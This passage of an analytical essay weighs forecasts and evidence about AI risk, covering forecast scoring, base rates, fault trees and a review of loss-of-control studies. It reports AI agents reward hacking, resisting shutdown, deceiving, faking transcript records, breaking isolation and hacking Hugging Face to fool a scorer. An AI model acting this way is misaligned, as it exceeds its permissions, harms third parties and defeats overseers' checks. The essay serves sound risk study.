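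The critics also worry that the logarithmic score encourages high numbers, because it heavily penalizes a forecaster for giving too low a probability to something that happens. But saying 1% instead of one in a million improves her expected score only if she thinks the true chance is above roughly 0.11%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the values she thinks possible, not by exaggerating, though that average can be far above the middle value. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, she should report about 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly note that this may not be what people mean by her "true belief", but it is the right figure for a decision she has to make today.

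They make a better argument without F and G. They imagine somebody with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because forecasting elections is nothing like forecasting aliens. It would be easy to find 1,000 rare events to test people on, such as whether a particular volcano will erupt this month or a particular bank will fail. A forecaster who did well on all of them would have shown that she handles small probabilities carefully, but not that she knows anything about superintelligence.

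### The record on AI

Questions about AI are a closer match, and forecasters have now answered many of them. The 2022 tournament asked 172 questions, and 38 had answers by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI had improved faster than the participants expected. On three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI models), superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and domain experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%, which would mean penalties of 3.8 and 2.5 on the logarithmic score.

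The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply slow to believe in new technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000. The actual figure was 10,000.

Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate over the 38 questions, and the superforecasters did worse on the four about AI. These results don't support Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 argument that if we give these forecasts any weight, we should prefer the superforecasters'. They based it on past research which found that experts in a subject forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. The four AI questions are weak evidence, though, because the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models probably accounts for most of the four misses.

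According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend will continue. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The group's median didn't beat the trend either, but it did better than a typical member by about one standard deviation, which is a reason to prefer a median to any single engineer's number, including Hubinger's.

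A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 is a useful test of the worried side, because three-quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with two other groups that included the survey's organisers, compared the respondents' forecasts for the end of the year with what happened.

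| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: problems from cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
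| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Although these forecasters were very worried, their errors went in both directions. They overestimated public concern and one of the five benchmarks, but underestimated two other benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculated that if they had tripled the correct figure, $6.4 billion, they would still have reached only $19.2 billion.

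Forecasters have also overestimated revenue. The scorecard *Situational Awareness*, which grades a 2024 essay of the same name by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, finds AI revenue well below the annual rate of about $100 billion that he sketched. It also marks as wrong his claim that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, because Chinese models are only about three to six months behind.

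More recent forecasts have again tended to be too low. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, a panel forecast the longest software task, in human working hours, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The question stays open until the end of December, so the forecasts could still prove right, but only if there is very little progress in the rest of the year.

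A forecaster who predicts one year ahead well can still be wrong about the next ten, because one bad input can throw off a long-range model. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published the best-known attempt to predict when human-level AI would arrive by comparing computers with the brain. Her forecast depended partly on how quickly algorithms would improve. According to Alexander's later assessment, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate makes algorithms nearly four times better, and the actual rate makes them more than 240 times better. Her short-range forecasting is still strong, and she came third out of 421 in the survey for 2025.

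Some records are hard to interpret because the forecasts had no probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That would be an excellent record if others had given each event a one in ten chance, but a poor one if the events had been nearly certain. The report deserves credit for publishing its misses, but readers can't work out its calibration from a count of hits.

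### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is full of dated details, partly so that people can check its scenario. The AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), compares the pace of real events with the scenario's pace. If the scenario reaches some level in six months and the world takes twelve, the pace is 50%. The review concludes that the measurable parts of 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

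The 65% figure covers some very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model managed 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead seemed to be two months at most.

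The overall figure also depends on how the graders average the results. Averaging over categories, such as revenue or computing power, gives about 65%, while averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%. The graders prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they think is a weaker indicator of how soon powerful AI will arrive. Their reason is sensible, and they deserve credit for choosing the less flattering number.

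The length of the coding tasks that AI can do grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model in which events went as fast as in the story. But it grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. Both comparisons are fair, as long as readers know whether the forecast being tested is the one the model implied or the one the public saw.

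*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, graded the scenario again and found that the pace had risen to 70–90%. Kokotajlo took 75% as his working figure. Progress may have sped up, but the team had also changed the test by dropping its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, one of which had gone badly, and its late-2025 predictions about computing power. The team said its biggest error was its prediction about public attention to AI, though it thought it might have picked the wrong poll to measure this. In the scenario, China's government also brings its AI companies together in a national project by the middle of 2026, which had not happened.

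Outsiders have also checked the scenario. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* reviewed 53 predictions and counted 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The 27 successes are 51% of all the predictions and 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict. The staff of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had studied the scenario team's model before publication and expected slower progress. A year later they wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Their assessment is worth more than the team's own because they had disagreed with the team about the dates.

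Vague wording makes forecasts harder to grade. The story says that companies "frequently" update their models, and its authors gave themselves credit for this. One reader had taken the word to mean every day or week and would have given them a B or B minus. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem with a forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Its author decided in the summer that the forecast had failed, but later found the case more ambiguous. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasters often avoid this problem by making the question too narrow. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that AI would match human intelligence by 2040, but only because the question defined intelligence as doing well in graduate exams.

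People also treat changes in a forecaster's dates as results, as newspapers did when Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median for AI that could replace a company's human programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the first quarter of 2026. Neither move shows who is right. A forecaster who responds to evidence should move dates both earlier and later, and only the AI's arrival, or its failure to arrive, can settle the date.

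The grades so far also cover only the easy part of the story, a first year of clumsy digital assistants and rising revenues. They can't test what happens when AI does the research, because that comes later in the story. If later events slow down by the same factor as earlier ones, to 65% of the story's speed, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, but the first year can't show whether they will.

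### Scoring a forecast before the answer is known

Reciprocal scoring, by which the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts, can give them a reason to study the evidence, even though it sounds circular. Suppose you have to guess the median estimate that a large group of careful strangers will give for the chance of a nuclear war by 2050, and you can't ask them. If you expect them to study the evidence and get roughly the right answer, your best guess about their median is your own best estimate of the risk, so you have a reason to study the evidence too.

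Researchers have tried the method on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, where it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the method works only if more effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way of guessing what the others will say.

Both assumptions are doubtful for forecasts of extinction. The participants argued for four months and hardly changed their forecasts, so extra effort may not have brought them closer to the truth. The medians are also public now. In a repeat of the tournament, a superforecaster might believe that the risk is 5% but know that the last group of superforecasters had a median of 0.38%. If the prize goes to whoever best predicts the new group's forecasts, she should write down something near 0.4%, whatever she believes. The next tournament might then show less disagreement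 even if nobody had learned anything about the risk.

John Maynard Keynes described the same difficulty in 1936, using a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will find prettiest, whether or not they agree. Reciprocal scoring can detect forecasters who are careless or out of touch with their colleagues, but it can't detect an error that they all share.

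Readers can also mistake a forecast of people's judgments for a forecast of events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a later panel to predict what share of the panel's members would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030. The institute's report first presented these predictions as the probabilities of those futures, and the institute changed the wording after readers objected.

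### From capabilities to harm

Many of the people who are worried about AI have a decent record of predicting how fast it improves, but the results so far don't suggest that their record makes them likely to be right about the danger too. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, the people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

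The forecasting record probably doesn't settle much. Benchmarks and revenue are evidence about how soon somebody will build a very powerful AI, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would kill everyone, which is where the two sides mostly disagree. A superforecaster whose Olympiad forecast was much too late therefore has a good reason to expect very powerful AI sooner, and so to raise her estimate of the risk somewhat, but she can still put it well below the experts' figure without contradicting herself.

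Fast progress has weakened the case of any sceptic whose *only* reason for calm was that AI would improve slowly. Suppose someone said in 2022 that the risk of extinction was negligible because machines wouldn't win a gold medal in mathematics for decades. That forecast was wrong, so they now need a different reason to think the risk is negligible.

Very few forecasts of harm can be checked yet. One question in the 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI attributes the error mainly to forecasters underestimating how much a model could help somebody without expert training. The rating is closer to harm than a mathematics score, but it is still a company's opinion of what its model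 could help people do, and it can rise without anyone being hurt. OpenAI also decides which categories to rate. It removed persuasion in April, so a similar question about that category was never resolved.

Forecasters seem to have been too pessimistic about at least one actual harm. Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author as acknowledging that "AI propaganda hasn’t been as effective as feared". One example can't establish a bias, but people who score AI forecasts should collect more of them, because a forecaster could easily expect AI to improve more slowly than it does and still overestimate the harm it causes.

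Predictions about the goals of AI systems are even harder to grade. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the team could strictly check its figures for benchmarks and revenue, but that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. He hoped that researchers who study the inside of models would eventually provide measurements. Until they do, forecasters' track record will grow fastest on subjects like benchmarks and revenue, which matter least to the dispute over AI risk.

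The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would count heavily in the experts' favour on the speed of AI progress. The forecasts of extinction by 2030 can also be scored then, but both groups gave such low probabilities that humanity's survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.0002.

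## Evidence for an event that has not happened

People who doubt the warnings often point out that AI hasn't caused a catastrophe, or say there is "no evidence" that it will. These points are more reassuring the harder people have looked for such evidence.

A friend who says there is no evidence of mice in her house may never have been down to the cellar. She may have looked into it once and seen nothing, or she may have sprinkled flour on the floor every night for a month without finding a footprint. Her statement is true in all three cases, but only the flour test gives you much reason to think there are no mice.

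Much AI safety research has had little outside scrutiny. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie graded the papers alone. At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with outside checks on as many as 27.8% of such papers. Still, when a paper reports that a safety method works, or that a model has a dangerous tendency, there is a good chance that nobody else has checked the claim.

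### Four years without a catastrophe

ChatGPT came out almost four years ago, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe since. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe in any given year, the chance of four years without one is (1 − *p*)⁴. When *p* is 53%, this is about 5%. So after four years without a catastrophe, we can rule out only yearly chances above 53% at 95% confidence.

This doesn't make 53% a sensible estimate. Nearly everyone thinks the yearly risk is far lower, but they have other reasons for thinking so. If the risk were 1% a year, or roughly 10% over a decade, there would be a 96% chance of four clean years. Ruling out 1% a year by counting would take about 300 clean years.

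Even the 53% bound assumes that the systems stay the same, but they have changed enormously. A clean record for the chatbots of 2023 is evidence about those chatbots, and it doesn't show that more capable systems will be safe.

NASA relied too heavily on the Space Shuttle's clean record. The shuttle had flown 24 missions before *Challenger* broke up on the 25th flight, in January 1986. Those 24 flights could rule out only failure rates above about 12% per flight. Some NASA managers had still put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers' estimates were closer to one in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, pointed out that, at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the end of the programme.

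Counting failures can't establish very low risks, even in aviation. Navaie notes that American regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. To show this through flights alone, airlines would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers instead test the parts, often until they break, and reason from the results, but nobody can responsibly test a superintelligence until it breaks.

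### How much one observation should change your mind

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, breaks out of a test. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that an incident like this has a 90% chance of happening if people will eventually lose control of AI and a 60% chance if they will keep it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5.

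Someone who put the chance of losing control at 5% had odds of 5 to 95. She multiplies the 5 by 1.5, which gives 7.5 to 95, or about 7%. The incident should barely change her mind, even if it was frightening and people who expect disaster predicted it, because it was also likely if all goes well. If it had had only a 9% chance of happening in a safe world, the ratio would have been 10 instead of 1.5, and she should have raised her estimate from 5% to about 34%.

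The same method works when nobody finds anything. Say you began with a 10% suspicion that you had mice. Leaving flour on the floor for a month would reveal them 95% of the time, so if no footprints appear, your suspicion should fall to about 0.6%. A glance round the door would reveal them perhaps 10% of the time, so if you see nothing, your suspicion should fall only to 9%. If nobody has looked, it should stay at 10%. Testing AI is harder because an AI, unlike a mouse, may recognize the test and change its behavior.

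Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof echoes the saying, made famous by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Andreessen has a point. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. To reach even odds, the superforecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 260, and the expert would need about 32. One incident with a ratio of 1.5 would leave both far short of even odds.

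Strong evidence can look ordinary. Any particular set of numbers has a one in 45 million chance of winning Britain's main lottery, yet people believe a newspaper's report of the winning numbers. They are right to, because a newspaper would almost never print exactly those numbers by mistake. Several weak pieces of evidence can also add up. Eight independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 26, which is enough to raise a probability from 5% to 57%.

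The saying also leaves open which claims count as extraordinary. Andreessen thinks it extraordinary that AI might destroy humanity, while someone else might think it extraordinary that people could control machines far cleverer than themselves for centuries. Each can ask the other for extraordinary evidence, but they will be arguing about their starting probabilities.

### Near misses

A precursor is a lesser event that would probably come before the feared one. Before the *Challenger* disaster, for example, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights, and managers took the shuttle's safe return as a sign that the damage was acceptable.

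The nuclear industry had a warning before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so there was little harm. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made a similar mistake, and about half the core melted.

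Precursors can provide a rough rate for accidents. In a 1982 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Minarick and Kukielka reviewed about 19,400 incident reports from American nuclear plants, picked out 169 precursors, and estimated how close each had come to severe damage. They concluded that a plant would suffer such damage about once every 220 to 590 years of operation. The industry thought this estimate was far too pessimistic, but both sides were arguing about the same list of events.

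There is now a list of incidents for AI as well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR published a report in May 2026 documenting 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. For example, agents escaped from test environments, faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

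These 44 incidents should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence, because many of them probably have the same cause, such as training that rewards a model for passing tests however it does so. After the first few, another incident is likely whether or not people will keep control, so it adds little evidence. If the incidents were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 56 million, and everyone should be practically certain of disaster. We also can't calculate a rate from the 44 incidents without knowing how many times agents had the same opportunity and behaved. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically, which would help with this.

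### Fault trees

Engineers often estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by working backwards from it. They ask which failures would have to occur together, then which smaller failures would cause each of those, until they reach parts whose failure rates they know. The resulting diagram is called a fault tree. If a hospital loses power only when both the mains and the backup generator fail, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given week, the chance of a blackout that week is 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000.

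That is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance of a flood that would knock out both. The chance of a blackout is then about 0.51%, roughly fifty times higher, although the mains and the generator are otherwise as reliable as before.

The best-known fault trees come from the Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team, which estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from a hundred reactors with the danger from meteorites.

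A few months before the study's final version appeared, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was looking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to some insulation. The fire burned about 1,600 cables and disabled several safety systems at once, including some meant to back each other up. Operators had to improvise to keep the core cool. Critics thought the study had handled this kind of shared failure badly.

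In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group couldn't say whether those estimates were too high or too low. The Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. American reactors had run for fewer than about 500 years in total by then, so the study's estimated rate implied about a 2.5% chance that any core would have melted. Rasmussen's defenders pointed out that he had warned about small leaks and human error when regulators were more worried about large pipes bursting. The study seems to have been better at finding weak points than at estimating the total risk.

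People can draw a fault tree for loss of control in which an agent tries something dangerous, the monitoring system misses it, and the staff fail to stop it in time. If the chances of these are 10%, 5% and 20%, and the failures are independent, the combined chance is 0.1%. But engineers have records of thousands of pumps, and nobody has comparable records for any of these three numbers. A capable agent might also try to disable the monitoring, which a pump doesn't do, and then the failures would be far from independent. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its calculations, but sabotage by the AI is the main concern in an AI fault tree.

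### Theory

Theory can give reason to expect such sabotage before anyone sees it. In 2012 Bostrom argued that an agent with almost any goal has reason to stay in operation, gather resources and resist interference, because these help it reach the goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a related result, that for idealised agents the best strategy under most ways of assigning rewards is to keep many options open.

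A language model isn't an idealised agent, so the theorem is more useful for deciding what to look for than for estimating how likely it is. Like a detailed scenario, a longer theoretical argument can fail at any step. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that people can build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, that they will build it, that it will have the wrong goals and that it will then try to take power. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before, the conclusion has a 41% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the conclusion has a 6% chance. Reasonable people could easily differ by that much, so it makes sense to look for the predicted behaviour in real models.

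### What experiments on models have found

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded this research more thoroughly than anyone had before, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They chose 19 studies that had tested for eight properties that theorists think would contribute to an AI escaping human control.

For each study, they asked whether the test measures what its designers say it measures (construct validity), whether it covers the whole property or only part of it (content validity), and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory (external validity). Construct validity is in doubt, for example, when a model that seems to recognise that it is being tested may only have memorised the questions.

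Three of the authors separately graded each study on each question as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority grade usually stood. A single "insufficient" grade made the study's evidence speculative. If a study had no "insufficient" grades and at least two "reasonable" ones, its evidence made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the results pointed the other way. Evidence from the remaining studies made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

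They then combined the studies of each property. A property was rated "highly plausible" only if at least one study had received that rating and no credible study had contrary results. If the weaker studies mostly agreed, the property got the weak verdict in that direction, and if they were split about evenly, it was rated speculative. The counts below add up to 25 because some studies tested more than one property.

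| Property | Studies that found it | Studies that found against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: making plans and carrying them out unaided | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation: pursuing a wrong goal that worked well in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
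| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how people score it | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs to get something | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

One of the reward-hacking experiments shows why the verdicts are so cautious. Carson Denison and colleagues trained models in a series of situations that rewarded cheating, which progressed from telling users what they wanted to hear to more blatant kinds. In new situations, some models went further than anything in their training and rewrote the program that scored them. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training didn't eliminate the behavior. The result is impressive, but ordinary training may not include such a series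 of opportunities to cheat.

The self-preservation studies have a similar weakness. Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 major models in invented crises, and some models did harmful things to avoid being replaced. But in these scenarios a model could protect its goal only by doing harm, so it may have just been solving the problem it was given.

The only study strong enough for a "highly" verdict pointed towards safety. Mary Phuong and colleagues gave models tasks that required them to understand their own situation, and the models failed. This is evidence that those models, at least, lacked situational awareness, and it is much better evidence than an absence of tests would be.

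Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence by calling loss of control "weakly plausible". In Friedman and Zeckhauser's terms, that describes how reliable the evidence is, not how probable the event is. A danger with a 0.1% chance and one with a 40% chance could both be weakly plausible. Uuk and colleagues didn't calculate this verdict from the eight properties, because nobody knows how the properties combine or whether an AI with all eight would escape control.

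The grades are less solid than the grading rules make them look. Nearly 79% of the individual grades were "proceed with caution", so almost any study with a positive finding would end up as weakly plausible. All three graders agreed on 60% of the 75 final grades, and two of the three agreed on nearly all the rest. The graders could also see AI-generated lists of possible flaws, so their judgements weren't completely independent. Under stricter grading, six of the eight properties would be speculative and only deception would still be weakly plausible. Under more generous grading, agency and deception would be highly plausible and the other six weakly plausible.

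Uuk and Koivula work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause in AI development, so a cautious verdict from them is somewhat more believable than an alarming one would be. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results. They argue that this makes their finding more secure, because even a selection that favoured evidence of danger supported only a weak verdict. Their argument holds for the word "weakly" but less well for "plausible", because studies that found nothing may be missing.

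The studies cover only systems released up to the middle of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. The studies also leave out the possibility that people will gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can't take them back, so the assessment provides no evidence for or against that route to loss of control.

Better experiments may not fix the lack of realism. No study got a "reasonable" grade for external validity, and Uuk and colleagues think no study of the most dangerous properties could responsibly earn one. To find out whether a model can spread across the internet while people try to delete it, testers would have to let it try. So the evidence may stay weak even if the danger is real.

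Like other defenders of the theory, they add that weak results don't refute it, because the dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable systems.

### Does the model mean it?

Researchers often describe their findings in terms of human motives, such as scheming or wanting to survive. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, June 2026) argues that many such studies need stronger evidence for these claims. It proposes separating three kinds of claim. The first is that a model behaves in a certain way, for example that it makes false statements in 5% of tests. The second is that the behaviour has harmful effects in realistic use, such as misleading the people who read the statements. The third explains why the model behaves that way. The paper argues that a claim about intent needs evidence of the third kind, which researchers get by changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the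 behaviour changes too.

In one example, models interfered with their own shutdown even though their instructions told them to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that much of this interference came from ambiguous instructions and the models' tendency to prioritize finishing the task. If a confused model with no interest in surviving would often do the same thing, the likelihood ratio for self-preservation is close to 1.

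Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments on the methods themselves. In one, they had other AI models regrade existing model answers for misalignment. Between 3.7% and 12.9% of the same answers counted as misaligned, depending on the grader and the cut-off. In another, they tested programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These often flagged deception when a model was being sarcastic, translating somebody else's lie or playing an actor rehearsing a scene.

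A third experiment examined the finding that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general. The team trained a small model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Some of the reported effect may therefore come from any unusual training, even if the model has no hidden malicious character.

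None of this makes the behaviour safe, because a machine that misunderstands its instructions can still stop you from switching it off. Gupta and colleagues accept that people may act before they know the cause, but they object when researchers present an uncertain explanation as settled.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 some of these questions arose outside the laboratory. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems, and had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the outside world. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days investigating at OpenAI for METR, and they report what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

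ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its problems unintentionally had no valid solution. Agents stuck on impossible problems looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They mostly wanted to fool the automatic scorer, which they believed would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not turned that check on. About 700 of the agents then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scoring worked.

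The known damage was limited. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that the intruders accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, and that Hugging Face had found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told the magazine that the agent had not "gone rogue", because it had a task and cheated to complete it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent never deviated from its basic goal. TechCentral.ie blamed dreadful IT security and asked why nothing had physically separated the test from the internet. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, thinks that talking about the agents as if they were people protects OpenAI from scrutiny of its technical blunders.

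Mitchell attributed the incident to poor security, and the security does seem to have been poor. That explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that he saw no need to suppose the model had developed malicious goals of its own. But he thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI wanted, since breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task.

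| What the investigators found | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack, and agents recognised that it was outside their task | Capable agents will knowingly break rules to reach a goal | Whether they would do something much more harmful |
| About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, all in small tests | Agents can falsify the records that people use to check on them | Whether they would do it to deceive people, since the reasoning that investigators saw concerned only the scorer |
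| Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate organised themselves and shared out work | A safety plan that relies on agents working alone can fail | Whether better isolation would have prevented it |
| Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others | Agents will cooperate at a cost to themselves | Whether such a group would resist people who tried to stop it |

The result in the last row is awkward for both sides. Theorists of instrumental convergence expect agents to protect themselves, and these agents often did the opposite. But it isn't obviously reassuring that hundreds of agents made sacrifices for a common project.

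ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, passes on a more optimistic argument from the researcher Herbie Bradley, that cheating on a test doesn't imply instrumental convergence. ndurner adds that the models showed no self-preservation, gathered no resources and didn't fight when people contained them. This goes too far about resources. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had used a hacked cloud account and had gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own systems. They did so in order to cheat, but the theory says that agents will gather resources as a means to whatever goal they have. The rest of the argument holds up better, as nobody has shown that the agents wanted anything beyond passing the test.

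How strongly the Hugging Face incident suggests that people will lose control of AI depends on how likely it would have been even if they were going to keep control. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the findings "exactly what has been predicted". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* defends the view that a misaligned AI went rogue, but also observes that models had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become as good at hacking as the best humans. Together, those two facts made an incident of roughly this kind likely whether or not people will keep control. The more convincing that explanation is, the weaker the incident is as evidence that they will lose it.

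The cooperation is harder to explain away, because fewer people seem to have expected it. But the same seems true of people who fear AI. thezvi thought that readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as too on the nose. The likelihood ratio can be near 1 when an event surprises both sides, as it can when both sides expected the event.

With the invented figures of 90% and 60%, someone who began at 5% should now be at about 7%. If they had thought such an attack only 10% likely, instead of 60%, in a world where people keep control, they should now be at about 32%. People can easily claim afterwards that they expected the attack all along, so the reactions of those who wrote down a probability beforehand deserve the most attention.

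Cotra reacted much more strongly than that 7%. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She has seen far more of the evidence than nearly anyone else. But nobody has a scale for measuring how close we are to a takeover, and the second half of the way could be much harder than the first.

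The evidence has gaps. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. They also searched the transcripts for larger or subtler forgeries and found none. They make the reasonable argument that if any agent had managed a big forgery, they would expect to have seen some medium-sized ones too. But the AI doing the searching had missed at least one forgery they already knew about, so the search is only weak evidence that there were no others.

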